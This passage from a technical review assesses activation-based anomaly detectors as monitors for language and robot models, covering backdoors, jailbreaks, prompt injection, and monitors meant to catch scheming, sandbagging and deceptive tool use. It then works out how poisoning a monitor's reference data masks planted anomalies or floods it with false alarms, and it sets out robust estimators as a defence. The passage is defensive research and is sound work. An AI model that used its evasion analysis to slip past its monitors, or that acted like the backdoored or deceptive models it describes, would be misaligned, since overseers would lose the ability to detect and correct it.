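Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes, but most of these detectors make the same ones. The Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, for example, tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, as their correlation of 0.97 suggests. EleutherAI also tried more elaborate descriptions of normal activations, and most scored about the same as the plain Mahalanobis distance. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.741 on raw activations and 0.737 on the output of a normalising flow, while two sparse-autoencoder scores reached 0.729 and 0.737. The flow's own density did worse, at 0.581, possibly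 because fine-tuning had shifted the activations after the flow was trained.

Attribution patching gave a more independent signal. It estimates how much replacing part of the model's internal computation, for instance with an average value, would change its answer. The results of one attribution-based detector correlated at only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. On Mistral's NLI questions, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 on attributions and 0.513 on activations.

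Even so, combining activations with attributions in simple ways did not help. In EleutherAI's earlier tests on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 on activations alone, 0.850 when the researchers merged activations with attributions, and 0.843 when they averaged the two scores. Averaging can hide a good signal if the other score is mostly noise on that task, and the operator doesn't know in advance which score to trust. EleutherAI put this work on hold, saying it might return with a substantially new approach. Keenan and colleagues have since stopped using distances and instead compare how the model's outputs on different inputs depend on its parameters.

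### Backdoors, jailbreaks and injected instructions

Min and colleagues report much better results on three kinds of attack with Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), their monitor of layer-to-layer changes.

For the backdoor tests, the researchers fine-tuned four models to respond to a trigger by expressing negative sentiment or refusing the request. They used seven kinds of trigger, including an inserted word, an added instruction, and a particular syntax or writing style. Without a defence, nearly all the triggered inputs produced the backdoor behaviour. The jailbreak tests used ordinary models and three ways of getting them to comply with harmful requests: a template telling the model it can "do anything now" (DAN), a string of gibberish optimised to break its safeguards (GCG), and a gentler role-play. As a control, they also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak. The injection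 tests hid an instruction in an email or a piece of code that the model had to process.

| Share of inputs flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor triggers, all 14 backdoors | 90.6% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG jailbreaks | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
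| Harmful requests with no jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Malicious code hidden in a coding question | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Clean prompts in the jailbreak test | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

LCF also flagged every injected text instruction in both the email and the coding tests. But as in the backdoor tests, its false alarm rate (last row of the table) exceeded the 10% target on all four models. On Llama, a plain harmful request was only about twice as likely as a clean prompt to raise an alarm.

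Plain harmful requests can be detected from a model's internals, despite these weak results. Min and colleagues also tested LLMScan, a supervised detector that measures how the model's computation changes when layers are skipped or tokens replaced. Trained on labelled examples of each attack, it had an AUROC of 0.986 on plain harmful requests to Llama, compared with 0.647 for LCF. LLMScan could learn from the labels which internal differences mattered, whereas LCF could only measure distance from normal. LLMScan is much slower because it needs 65 to 113 passes through the model per prompt.

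LCF was close to chance at recognising ordinary falsehoods. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, it separated incorrect answers from correct ones with an AUROC between 0.475 and 0.580 across three models. The researchers found that activations varied more from question to question when the answers were wrong, but did not shift consistently away from the normal average. A score that measures distance from that average detects little of this variation.

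LCF succeeded on most backdoors, while the detectors in the Alice and Bob experiments often failed. Two differences may explain this. Min and colleagues drew their clean test inputs from much the same distribution as the reference set, while Johnston and colleagues deliberately changed both the names and the difficulty. The backdoors also push the model towards one kind of response, such as a refusal, while Bob's answers still depend on the question. Neither study isolates these factors, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

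Model capability doesn't explain the gap either. Johnston and colleagues found anomalies harder to detect in Llama, the more capable of their two models, but LCF flagged more GCG jailbreaks and plain harmful requests on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than on the smaller version.

### When harmless inputs are new

A deployed monitor will encounter legitimate inputs unlike those in its reference set. *TMT* (2026) tests detectors on such inputs using robot models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The researchers fitted each detector to trigger-free runs of three simulated tasks, then tested it on seven other tasks. They counted a run as flagged if the detector raised an alarm at any point.

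The most revealing attack is GoBA, in which seeing a particular box makes the robot pursue the attacker's goal instead of the user's. Each movement can look ordinary even though the robot is heading for the wrong object. The table shows results when the reference set covered all the tasks and results on unfamiliar tasks.

| Detector | Familiar tasks: attacks flagged | Familiar tasks: false alarms | New tasks: attacks flagged | New tasks: false alarms |
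|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUP-MS (Mahalanobis distance plus layer statistics) | 99.2% | 62.8% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Deep SVDD (distance from a learned centre) | 61.8% | 4.0% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| LogpZO (normalising flow) | 99.6% | 11.6% | 0.3% | 41.4% |
| TMT | 95.4% | 0.6% | 83.4% | 8.6% |

Deep SVDD flagged exactly three sevenths of both attacks and normal runs on the new tasks. This would happen if it flagged every run of three of the seven tasks, with or without the trigger. LogpZO did worse, flagging far more normal runs than attacks. For both detectors, the change of task obscured any signal from the backdoor.

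DUP-MS, an adaptation of the backdoor defence by Hu and colleagues, failed in several ways. On BadVLA, an attack that uses a white patch to make the robot fail its task, its AUROC was 0.001, meaning it scored nearly every attacked run as more normal than nearly every clean one. In a test with a real robot, it scored every GoBA attack as more anomalous than every normal run (AUROC 1.000), but it still raised false alarms on two thirds of the normal runs. The researchers had set the threshold using two familiar tasks, and most normal runs of the two new tasks exceeded it.

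TMT combines a model of the tokens that enter the network with a model that predicts how activations change between layers. On DropVLA, an attack that makes the robot open its gripper, the token model detected 100% of attacks on familiar tasks but only 15.2% on new ones. The layer-change model detected 72% on familiar tasks and 73.6% on new ones. This suggests that changes between layers may be more stable across tasks than the activations at the network's input, which would also support LCF's use of layer differences.

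However, TMT chooses which pair of layers to monitor after flagging and confirming an incident on a familiar task. Its results on new tasks therefore assume that the backdoor has already been detected once in familiar conditions, an advantage that a detector facing a new attack would lack.

Anomaly detectors for language models also raise false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a guard model, a classifier trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. They fitted a Mahalanobis detector to its activations on safe conversations and added the two scores together, setting the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm. When they translated safe conversations into Swahili, the combined score flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard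 model alone flagged none.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set cut this false alarm rate to 7.6%, with no change in the average share of unsafe conversations caught. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the inputs are harmless. This advantage depends on the check. If 20 examples can make a whole language look normal, an adversary who slips a similar number into the reference set may be able to make harmful conversations look normal too.

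### How much evidence is there on deception?

There is little direct evidence that unsupervised activation detectors catch deception or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The closest experiments use backdoors as a stand-in, monitor a different model from the one that deceives, or detect differences between groups of inputs rather than in individual inputs.

Feng and colleagues cover the widest range of behaviour. They trained their guard models on data that left out certain kinds of failure, then tested them on those kinds. With Gemma 2 9B as the guard model, adding the Mahalanobis distance produced these changes in the share of unsafe conversations caught:

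| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Concealing the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lying about a missing tool or failed call | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The gains are consistent but modest, and the monitor still missed more than 90% of the deception about tools. The detector examined the guard model's activations while the guard model read finished conversations. The experiment therefore tests whether reading a deceptive conversation produces unusual activations, not whether a model's own activations become unusual when it deceives.

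In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) do monitor the model that misbehaves, and they describe their system as a way to catch deceptive behaviour. Their positive examples are prompts containing a backdoor trigger that makes the model produce harmful text. On Llama-2 7B's activations, the Mahalanobis distance caught every triggered prompt, but its AUROC was only 0.63. At least 37% of normal prompts must therefore also have raised an alarm, since a detector that caught every triggered prompt with fewer false alarms would have had a higher AUROC. On Llama-3 8B, the AUROC was 0.89. These results are evidence about detecting backdoors, but much weaker evidence about detecting a model that deceives without a trigger.

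*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a more encouraging result for sandbagging. It tests a version of Gemma 2 that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a trigger. The detector compares the suspect model's activations with those of a second model trained to imitate them, and it found a very large anomaly on the group of ordinary multiple-choice prompts. This could help an auditor distinguish a model that is hiding its ability from one that is weak. But the auditor has to include a relevant group of prompts, and because the method scores whole groups, the result does not show that it could flag a single answer as the model gives it.

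*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a similar limit. In a simulated insider-trading setting, aggregate activations separated the different kinds of response at the population level, without labels for what each feature meant. According to the paper, this may help with assessing risk but does not yet give developers a control they could deploy.

Supervised probes have a stronger record, but their successes aren't evidence for anomaly detection. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.935 across five kinds of misaligned behaviour, on benchmarks that differ from the training data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests AI agents that pursue a hidden side task. With the threshold set to flag 1% of innocent steps, a probe caught the most sabotage for eight of nine models. The researchers set that threshold on the same scenarios they used for the test, which may inflate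 the results somewhat.

Labels do not guarantee success either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested probes trained on transcripts of models that had been told to sandbag, and found them about as useful as probes trained on simple examples of dishonesty. A probe can fail badly when its labels describe a slightly different problem from the one it is used on. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish misconceptions from correct statements, hoping that it would also recognise Bob's faulty rules, but its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.642, well below the Mahalanobis distance's 0.816.

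### How much is left for an adversary to do?

The results on clean data limit what any later defence can protect. Two examples from Min and colleagues show how much the margin between score and threshold can vary. In one, an instruction hidden in an email told Gemma-2-9B to ignore the user and reply in a cipher. This raised LCF's score from 3.61 to 34.84, far above the threshold of 5.75, so an adversary would have to remove most of that increase to get through. In the other, someone hid a malicious command in a coding question for Llama-3-8B. LCF scored this version at 3.65, slightly more normal than the clean version's 4.24 and below the threshold of 5.57, so the attack got through without any attempt to evade the monitor.

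An adversary who can choose between attacks might therefore look for one that barely changes the activations, instead of tampering with the reference set. The Llama results suggest that changing how a model judges city populations would work better for this than changing how it adds. The adversary would not need to know which detector the operator uses, since most activation-based scores fail on the same tasks.

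Experiments on contamination are most informative where the detector works well on clean data, such as arithmetic on Llama or backdoors on Gemma. In those cases, researchers can measure how much contamination lowers performance and how much of that loss a robust estimator recovers. If a detector's AUROC is already 0.49 on clean data, corrupted reference data can't make it much worse, and a more robust estimate of the mean or covariance may not help because the original estimate wasn't the problem.

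## How does contaminated reference data hide outliers or flag normal inputs?

Outliers in contaminated reference data can attract a statistical fit so strongly that they no longer stand out from it, which is called masking (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2026, *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*). The distorted fit can also make regular values look like outliers, which is called swamping. Masking produces false negatives and swamping produces false positives (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*).

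Statisticians usually study outliers already in a dataset, while a monitor's operator worries more about later inputs that resemble those outliers. The same formulas apply to both because the detector scores a new activation with the mean and covariance it estimated from the reference set.

### Seventy-five metal plates

Philips measured nine characteristics of 677 thin metal plates from a new production line for television parts. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008) use these measurements to illustrate masking in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*. They computed each plate's Mahalanobis distance using the mean and covariance of all 677 plates. The cutoff was 4.36, because 97.5% of distances fall below that value for normally distributed data in nine dimensions. Only a few isolated plates exceeded it, which is unremarkable for a new production line.

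They then repeated the calculation with a robust estimator, which fits the mean and covariance to a tightly grouped majority of the plates. Plates 491 to 565 now stood out as a group far from the rest, revealing a change in the production process that the ordinary distances had hidden. The robust distances also showed a change after the first 100 plates. The engineers at Philips investigated and interpreted both findings.

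*High finite-sample efficiency and robustness based on distance-constrained maximum likelihood* (2013) identifies the same run of plates with a different robust estimator. But in *A Fast Iterative Robust Principal Component Analysis Method* (2025), two of the four methods tested failed to separate these plates from the others. One was ordinary principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance.

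The distances can look as expected even when the data contain two populations. Hubert and colleagues describe a survey of 132,402 objects in the night sky, where the ordinary distances roughly followed the distribution expected for one homogeneous group. Robust distances split the objects into two groups, which astronomers recognised as mainly stars and mainly galaxies. An operator who checks only that the reference scores have the expected distribution could therefore miss a large contaminating group.

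*Finding an unknown number of multivariate outliers* (Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli, 2009) shows masking develop one observation at a time in data on 100 forged Swiss banknotes. The researchers started with a small subset that contained no obvious outliers and gradually added the notes closest to the current fit. Once the subset reached 85 notes, the nearest remaining note was clearly an outlier. Adding it moved the estimates slightly towards the other outliers, so the next one looked less remote. The researchers concluded that 15 of the notes formed a loose cluster of outliers, perhaps the work of a second forger.

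### Why an extreme group can get a modest score

Suppose a fraction ε of the reference set sits at a single point, *t* standard deviations from the clean mean in some direction. If the clean data have mean 0 and variance 1 in that direction, the contaminated set has

mean = ε*t*

variance = (1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)*t*² = (1 − ε)(1 + ε*t*²)

The first term of the variance comes from the spread of the clean data, and the second from the gap between the two groups. The planted point is now (1 − ε)*t* from the mean, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is

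*d*² = (1 − ε)²*t*² / [(1 − ε)(1 + ε*t*²)] = (1 − ε)*t*² / (1 + ε*t*²)

A fit to clean data would give a squared distance of *t*², which has no upper limit. With contaminated data, the denominator also grows with *t*², so the squared distance never exceeds (1 − ε)/ε.

At ε = 5%, this ceiling is 19, just under the nine-dimensional cutoff of 19.02. A point 10 standard deviations away would score 100 under a clean fit and 15.8 under the contaminated one. At 1,000 standard deviations, the scores would be a million and 19. The 75 Philips plates made up 11% of the data, so if they had been identical, none could have had a distance above 2.8. The real plates varied, so some could have had higher distances, but a group of that size can easily stay below 4.36.

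The ceiling exists because the Mahalanobis distance measures displacement in units of the reference set's spread. In any one direction, the squared distances of the reference examples average exactly 1, so 5% of the examples cannot all have squared distances above 20, because they alone would push the average above 1.

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, came across this limit while studying disk drives in backup servers. The disks worked in groups of 14, and each disk's score was its distance from the group's average usage, in standard deviations. Across more than 45,000 groups, no score exceeded 3.474. The team that supplied the data suspected a physical constraint, but the cause was arithmetic. If *k* of *n* values are outliers, no score can exceed

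√[(*n* − 1)(*n* − *k*) / (*nk*)]

In a group of 14 disks, a single outlier can have a z-score of at most 3.474. If two disks are equally slow, each can reach only 2.36, so an alarm set at 3 could catch one failing disk but would miss two. These groups can survive two disk failures but lose data if a third disk fails, so the alarm would stop working as the risk of data loss grew.

A larger sample helps only if the outliers become a smaller share of it. With five outliers, the formula allows a score of 4 once the sample has at least 86 values (Chamness and Traylor give 55, which does not satisfy their formula). An operator who samples from user traffic may not benefit from collecting more data if an adversary supplies a steady fraction of that traffic.

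Min and colleagues leave out one example at a time when they set their threshold, but this doesn't solve the problem either. If ten of the reference examples contain the same trigger, each fit that leaves one of them out still includes the other nine. Hubert and colleagues list leave-one-out diagnostics among the methods that can miss groups of outliers.

Masking is usually worst when the outliers lie close together, as *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found in simulations. In *Using Angles to Identify Concentrated Multivariate Outliers*, Juan and Prieto generated 200 points in 20 dimensions, with 20 of them in a compact cluster about 11 standard deviations from the rest. The outliers were obvious when they fitted the covariance to the other 180 points, but invisible when they fitted the mean and covariance to all 200. As the formula predicts,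 including the outliers in the fit reduces the squared distance of the cluster's centre from about 126 to 8, which is below the cutoff of about 34 for 20 dimensions.

### Masking in 4,096 dimensions

Planted inputs to a language model are unlikely to produce identical activations, so a more realistic example gives the planted activations the same spread as normal ones but a different mean. Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016) analyse a general version of this example in *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*.

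Suppose normal activations have 4,096 dimensions and follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction. The planted activations are centred 100 standard deviations away in one direction. For simplicity, assume the operator estimates the contaminated mean and covariance exactly, without shrinkage, and uses a fixed chi-squared cutoff of about 4,275, set for a 2.5% false positive rate.

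Under a clean fit, the anomalies' average squared distance is 14,096, far above the cutoff. Ordinary variation contributes 4,096 of this, or 1 per dimension, and the displacement contributes 100², or 10,000.

If planted examples make up 1% of the reference set, the estimated variance in their direction rises to

1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 100

The planted group is now 99 of the original standard deviations from the mean. Its direction contributes about (99² + 1)/100, or 98, to the average squared distance, instead of 10,001. The other 4,095 directions still contribute 1 each, so the total is about 4,193. This is below the cutoff, so the detector misses most new anomalies of the same kind.

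| Planted share of the reference set | Average squared distance of similar anomalies | Anomalies missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,096 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 5,003 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 4,290 | 44% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 4,193 | 82% | 0.78 |
| 5% | 4,114 | 96% | 0.56 |

The average falls below the cutoff at about 0.54% contamination, or 540 examples in a reference set of 100,000. A better threshold wouldn't fully fix the detector because the scores of normal and anomalous activations now overlap, as the falling AUROC shows.

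Every dimension adds random variation to the score, which can hide an outlier. Archimbaud and colleagues show that the expected gap between the squared distances of an outlier and a normal point does not depend on the number of dimensions *p*, but the standard deviation of that gap grows roughly as 2√*p*. A gap of 98 would be obvious in nine dimensions, where the standard deviation is about 6, but could be obscured in 4,096 dimensions, where it is about 128.

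A robust estimator could restore the original gap of about 10,000 in this example, but it would not remove the random variation. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, 20 of them outliers, Archimbaud and colleagues found the outliers harder to separate as the number of dimensions rose from 6 to 50, even when they used robust distances. They recommend scoring only a few well-chosen directions.

The same contamination also hides milder anomalies in the planted direction. Under a clean fit, an anomaly 30 standard deviations away would add 900 to the squared distance, enough for near-certain detection. With 1% contamination, that direction contributes only about 8.

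### How normal inputs become false alarms

Planted activations with normal spread cause almost no swamping in this model. Normal activations still have an average squared distance of about 4,095, so the false positive rate stays near 2.5%.

A tight cluster has a different effect. Suppose 5% of the reference set sits at a single point, 100 standard deviations away in one direction and exactly average in all the others. In those other 4,095 directions, the planted examples add no variation, so the estimated variance falls from 1 to 0.95. The average squared distance of a normal input becomes

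4,095 / 0.95 ≈ 4,310

This is above the fixed cutoff of 4,275, so about 64% of normal inputs would now raise an alarm instead of the intended 2.5%. The planted point has a squared distance of only 19, so the detector scores it as far more typical than any normal activation.

Masking and swamping are linked here because the squared distances of the reference examples always average 4,096, the number of dimensions. If 5% of the examples have a squared distance of only 19, the other 95% must average about 4,310. Because the overall average is fixed, an operator can't detect contamination by checking it.

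When there are many dimensions, squared distances vary little relative to their average, so a small change in estimated variance has a large effect. Here, the standard deviation among normal inputs is about 2% of the average, so a 5% increase in squared distance puts most of them past the cutoff. With 1% contamination, the false positive rate would rise to about 6.6%. In nine dimensions, normal inputs' squared distances vary much more relative to their average, and the 5% cluster would leave the false positive rate at about 2%.

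In the extreme case, activations coincide exactly. Repeated copies of a prompt could cause this, and many prompts built from one template might come close. This could happen without an adversary, since automated requests could fill a sample of user traffic with near-duplicates. Even if those requests were harmless, the cluster they form could make ordinary requests look anomalous.

Swamping can be severe in other kinds of outlier detection too. Zhao and colleagues simulated regression data, where one variable depends on many others, and tested a method that measures each observation's influence by leaving it out. The method was meant to have a 5% error rate, but its false positive rate came close to 100% in a simulation designed to produce strong swamping.

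### Contamination has a direction

Planted examples inflate the estimated variance mainly along the direction where they differ from normal data, so they hide anomalies that deviate in the same direction but have little effect on the detection of others.

Suppose a new anomaly lies *s* standard deviations from the clean mean, at an angle *θ* to the planted direction. If the planted examples are extreme enough for the estimated variance to swamp any displacement in their direction, the part of the displacement that still counts towards the squared distance is about

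*s*² sin²*θ*

An anomaly at 90° to the planted examples keeps all of its original *s*², while one at 30° keeps a quarter and one at 10° keeps 3%. In the 4,096-dimensional example with 1% contamination, an anomaly 100 standard deviations away at 90° would still score about 14,095 on average.

Unrelated contamination should usually do little to hide a new anomaly, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. But directions inside a language model are not random. For example, two backdoors with different triggers might produce similar activations because both make the model refuse a request. Contamination from one could then help hide the other.

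Keenan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a detector that doesn't use activation distance. Reference examples with the same trigger weakened detection, while examples with a different trigger barely affected it. The Swahili conversations that Feng and colleagues added to their reference set also fit this explanation, since they made similar conversations look normal without weakening detection on other inputs.

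An adversary who wants to hide several unrelated kinds of anomaly has to divide the planted examples among them. In the 4,096-dimensional model, examples of each kind must make up about 0.54% of the reference set to bring that kind's average score down to the cutoff, so planting 5% in total would be enough for about nine kinds. Hiding a single backdoor is much easier, especially if the adversary can generate the planted examples with the trigger they intend to use later.

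A diagonal covariance can be harder to exploit in this way because it cannot represent extra variance along an arbitrary direction. Suppose the displacement of 100 standard deviations is spread evenly over 4,096 entries that are uncorrelated in normal data. Each entry then shifts by about 1.6 standard deviations, and 1% contamination raises its variance by only 2.4%. Similar anomalies would still score about 13,600 on average, compared with 4,193 under the full covariance. However, the diagonal covariance would not give this protection if the displacement were confined to one entry.

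In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that outliers in an image classifier's training data can make the Mahalanobis distance less sensitive to anomalies in the same direction. Their method adjusts the covariance estimate for each new input, reducing the variance along the direction of the input's activation before scoring it. To preserve the main structure of the normal data, it makes this adjustment only in the directions where the training data vary least. Strong contamination could defeat this method, because planted examples that greatly increase the variance in one direction may remove that direction from the set it adjusts.

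Another remedy is to keep outliers out of the fit, so that they can't mask one another. *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) shows that one robust method can still detect sufficiently extreme outliers even if someone replaces other observations with corrupted ones, as long as the outliers and replacements together number fewer than the observations the method leaves out of the fit.

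## How much contamination can a robust estimator withstand?

Statisticians usually compare robust estimators by their breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data that must be corrupted to push an estimate arbitrarily far from its correct value. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber helped simplify it for finite samples in the early 1980s (Davies and Gather, *The Breakdown Point*, 2007).

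Let *X* be a data set of *n* points and *T*(*X*) the estimate computed from it. The breakdown point is

ε\*(*T*, *X*) = (1/*n*) · min{ *m* : sup ‖*T*(*X*′) − *T*(*X*)‖ = ∞ }

Here *X*′ is any data set that an adversary could make by replacing *m* of the points with arbitrary values, and "sup" takes the worst case over all such data sets.

The mean has a breakdown point of 1/*n*, because an adversary can move it any distance by changing a single point. The median's breakdown point is ⌊(*n* + 1)/2⌋/*n*, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 11 values, an adversary must replace six to move the median any distance, since replacing five can move it only within the range of the original data.

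### Two outliers among eleven readings

Suppose an operator measures activations along one direction and gets nine normal readings, 1 to 9, and two planted ones, 40 and 42. A classical rule flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. The mean of all 11 readings is 11.5 and the standard deviation is 14.8, so the rule misses both planted readings, which are only 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations above the mean.

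A median-based rule replaces both estimates. It uses the median of the 11 readings, 6, as the center. For the spread, it uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the readings from that center, which is 3 here. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation on Gaussian data, giving 4.4. The planted readings now score 7.6 and 8.1, far above the cutoff of 3, and no normal reading scores above 1.2.

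### How a covariance estimate breaks

The eigenvalues *λ*₁ ≥ … ≥ *λ*ₚ of a covariance estimate are the estimated variances along its *p* principal directions. An adversary can break the estimate by driving the largest eigenvalue to infinity (explosion) or the smallest to zero (implosion). The breakdown point of a covariance estimator is the smallest fraction of bad data that can cause either.

The two failures affect the Mahalanobis distance in opposite ways, because it divides by these variances. For an estimated centre *m*, the squared distance always satisfies

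‖*x* − *m*‖² / *λ*₁ ≤ *d*²(*x*) ≤ ‖*x* − *m*‖² / *λ*ₚ

Explosion pushes the lower bound on the distance towards zero, so a remote anomaly can get a small distance, which is called masking. Implosion pushes the upper bound towards infinity, so an ordinary input can get an enormous distance, which is called swamping.

A very small amount of contamination may cause implosion when the data contain repeated values. Davies and Gather give an example with 11 readings, five of which equal 1.3. The other six are 1.0, 1.1, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9, so the median is 1.3 and the MAD is 0.2. If an adversary changes the 1.0 to 1.3, six of the 11 readings equal the median and the MAD falls to zero. Every reading other than 1.3 is then infinitely many "standard deviations" from the median. Without repeated values, the MAD would have withstood four bad readings out of 11.

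This could matter for detectors that use sparse features. A feature that is inactive on more than half of normal inputs has a median and MAD of zero even in clean data, so an operator cannot simply substitute the MAD for the standard deviation.

### The minimum covariance determinant

Taking the median of each activation entry separately would ignore the correlations between entries. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), the robust estimator that exposed the hidden group of Philips plates, estimates a centre and a full covariance matrix together. Peter Rousseeuw proposed it in the 1980s.

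The operator first chooses a number *h* between *n*/2 and *n*. The MCD then finds the *h* points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so a small one means the points form a compact cloud. The mean of these *h* points is the estimated centre. The estimated covariance is their covariance multiplied by a correction factor, because the most compact points understate the normal spread. Hubert and colleagues prefer this approach to searching for outliers directly because finding enough good points is easier than finding all the bad ones.

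Checking every subset is still impossible in practice. There are more than 10²⁴² ways to choose 750 points from 1,000. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, describe the approximate algorithm that most people use, FAST-MCD:

1. Draw *p* + 1 points at random and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Measure every point's Mahalanobis distance from this fit, and keep the *h* closest points.
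3. Fit a new mean and covariance to those *h* points, measure all the distances again, and keep the *h* closest. This is a concentration step.
4. Take two concentration steps from each of many random starts, and keep the ten results with the smallest determinants.
5. Continue those ten until the determinant stops falling, and choose the smallest.

A concentration step provably never increases the determinant, and leaves it unchanged only if the mean and covariance also stay the same. Since there are finitely many subsets, the process has to stop. It may stop at a subset that doesn't have the lowest determinant, so the algorithm uses many starts.

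The 11 readings show how a concentration step can recover from a bad start. With *h* = 8, suppose the algorithm starts with the two planted readings, 40 and 42. Their mean is 41, and the eight readings closest to it are 40, 42 and 4 to 9, which have a mean of 15.1 and a variance of 258. The eight readings closest to 15.1 are 2 to 9, so the next subset contains neither planted reading and its variance is only 6. Another step selects the same subset, so the algorithm stops.

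After finding the subset, FAST-MCD usually reweights the points. It computes each point's distance from the MCD fit, drops points whose squared distance exceeds the 97.5% chi-squared cutoff, and fits a final mean and covariance to the rest. This recovers information from good points outside the subset. With *h* near *n*/2 in ten dimensions, the unweighted variance estimates have an efficiency of 20.5%, so they need about five times as many clean points to match the ordinary covariance's precision. Reweighting raises the efficiency to 82% without lowering the breakdown point.

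Hubert and colleagues demonstrate the result on 59 Italian wines with 13 chemical measurements each. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances flagged none of the wines, while MCD-based distances showed seven clear outliers. Outliers had also distorted the correlation between malic acid and proline, which was −0.37 by the ordinary estimate and 0.10 under the MCD.

### What the choice of *h* protects against

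If the clean data have no special structure, the MCD's breakdown point is exactly

min(*n* − *h* + 1, *h* − *p*) / *n*

The first term is the number of bad points needed for explosion. As long as at least *h* good points remain, the algorithm can choose a subset containing only good points. With *n* − *h* + 1 bad points, every subset of size *h* contains at least one bad point, which the adversary can move arbitrarily far away.

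The second term is the number needed for implosion. In *p* dimensions, any *p* points lie on a common hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat sheet. If the adversary moves *h* − *p* other points onto it, the hyperplane contains *h* points with no variance perpendicular to it. The determinant of their covariance matrix is therefore zero, so the MCD selects them.

For the usual choices of *h*, the first term is smaller and the breakdown point is about (*n* − *h*)/*n*. Hubert and colleagues typically use *h* = 0.75*n*, so the estimator withstands about 25% contamination. They consider this enough for most applications, citing Hampel's observation that 10% outliers is quite common. But Hampel's 10% describes ordinary data errors, and an adversary who supplies much of an operator's user traffic might exceed it.

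Structure in the clean data can also lower the breakdown point. If *k* clean points lie on one hyperplane, the second term becomes *h* − *k*. Suppose one entry of the activation is exactly zero for 600 of 1,000 reference examples. With *h* = 750, the adversary needs to set that entry to zero in 150 more examples to make the covariance implode, so the breakdown point drops from 25% to 15%.

These figures assume that the algorithm finds the best subset. *Identification of Multivariate Outliers* (Filzmoser, 2005) cites an earlier test in which FAST-MCD, given 1,000 points in 30 dimensions, found the correct solution only up to 24% outliers. In theory, the estimator can withstand up to 48.5% at that size. One likely reason for the gap is that the algorithm starts from random subsets. At 24% contamination, a random subset of 31 points has about a 0.02% chance of containing no outliers, compared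 with 4% at 10% contamination. Concentration steps can correct some contaminated starts, but not all.

Hubert and colleagues' 2017 review describes a variant called DetMCD that replaces the random starts with six fixed ones, computed from quantities that outliers affect less, such as ranks. It is faster and less sensitive to outliers concentrated at one point. The standard MCD needs more examples than dimensions, and preferably at least five times as many, which means over 20,000 for a 4,096-entry activation.

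### Why the limit is 50%

The MCD is affine equivariant, which means that shifting, rotating or stretching the data changes its estimates in the same way. The distances therefore don't depend on the units or axes. No affine equivariant covariance estimator can have a breakdown point above 50%, and the same limit applies to any estimate of the centre that shifts with the data.

The proof for the centre uses only shifts. Take a clean data set *X* and move half its points by a large amount *λ* to get *Y*. Then move all of *Y* back by *λ* to get *Z*. This returns the first half to its original place and displaces the other half by −*λ*, so *Y* and *Z* each share half their points with *X*. An estimator that could withstand 50% corruption would have to give an answer near *T*(*X*) for both. But *Z* is *Y* shifted by −*λ*, so the two answers must differ by *λ*, which the adversary can make arbitrarily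 large.

*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) illustrates this with three readings, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and a copy of each shifted by *λ*. An operator could not tell from the six numbers alone which three are genuine, and would need outside information, such as where some of the examples came from.

For covariance, the limit is lower if many clean points lie on one hyperplane. When a fraction Δ of them do, affine equivariant estimators can withstand at most about (1 − Δ)/2 contamination. In the example where one entry is zero for 60% of the reference set, that limit is 20%.

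The ceiling describes the worst case, and an estimator can sometimes do better when the data have favourable structure. Davies and Gather suggest that an analyst may be able to find points lying very close to a straight line even if the other 99% of the data are noise. An operator shouldn't rely on this if the adversary can create an equally convincing structure.

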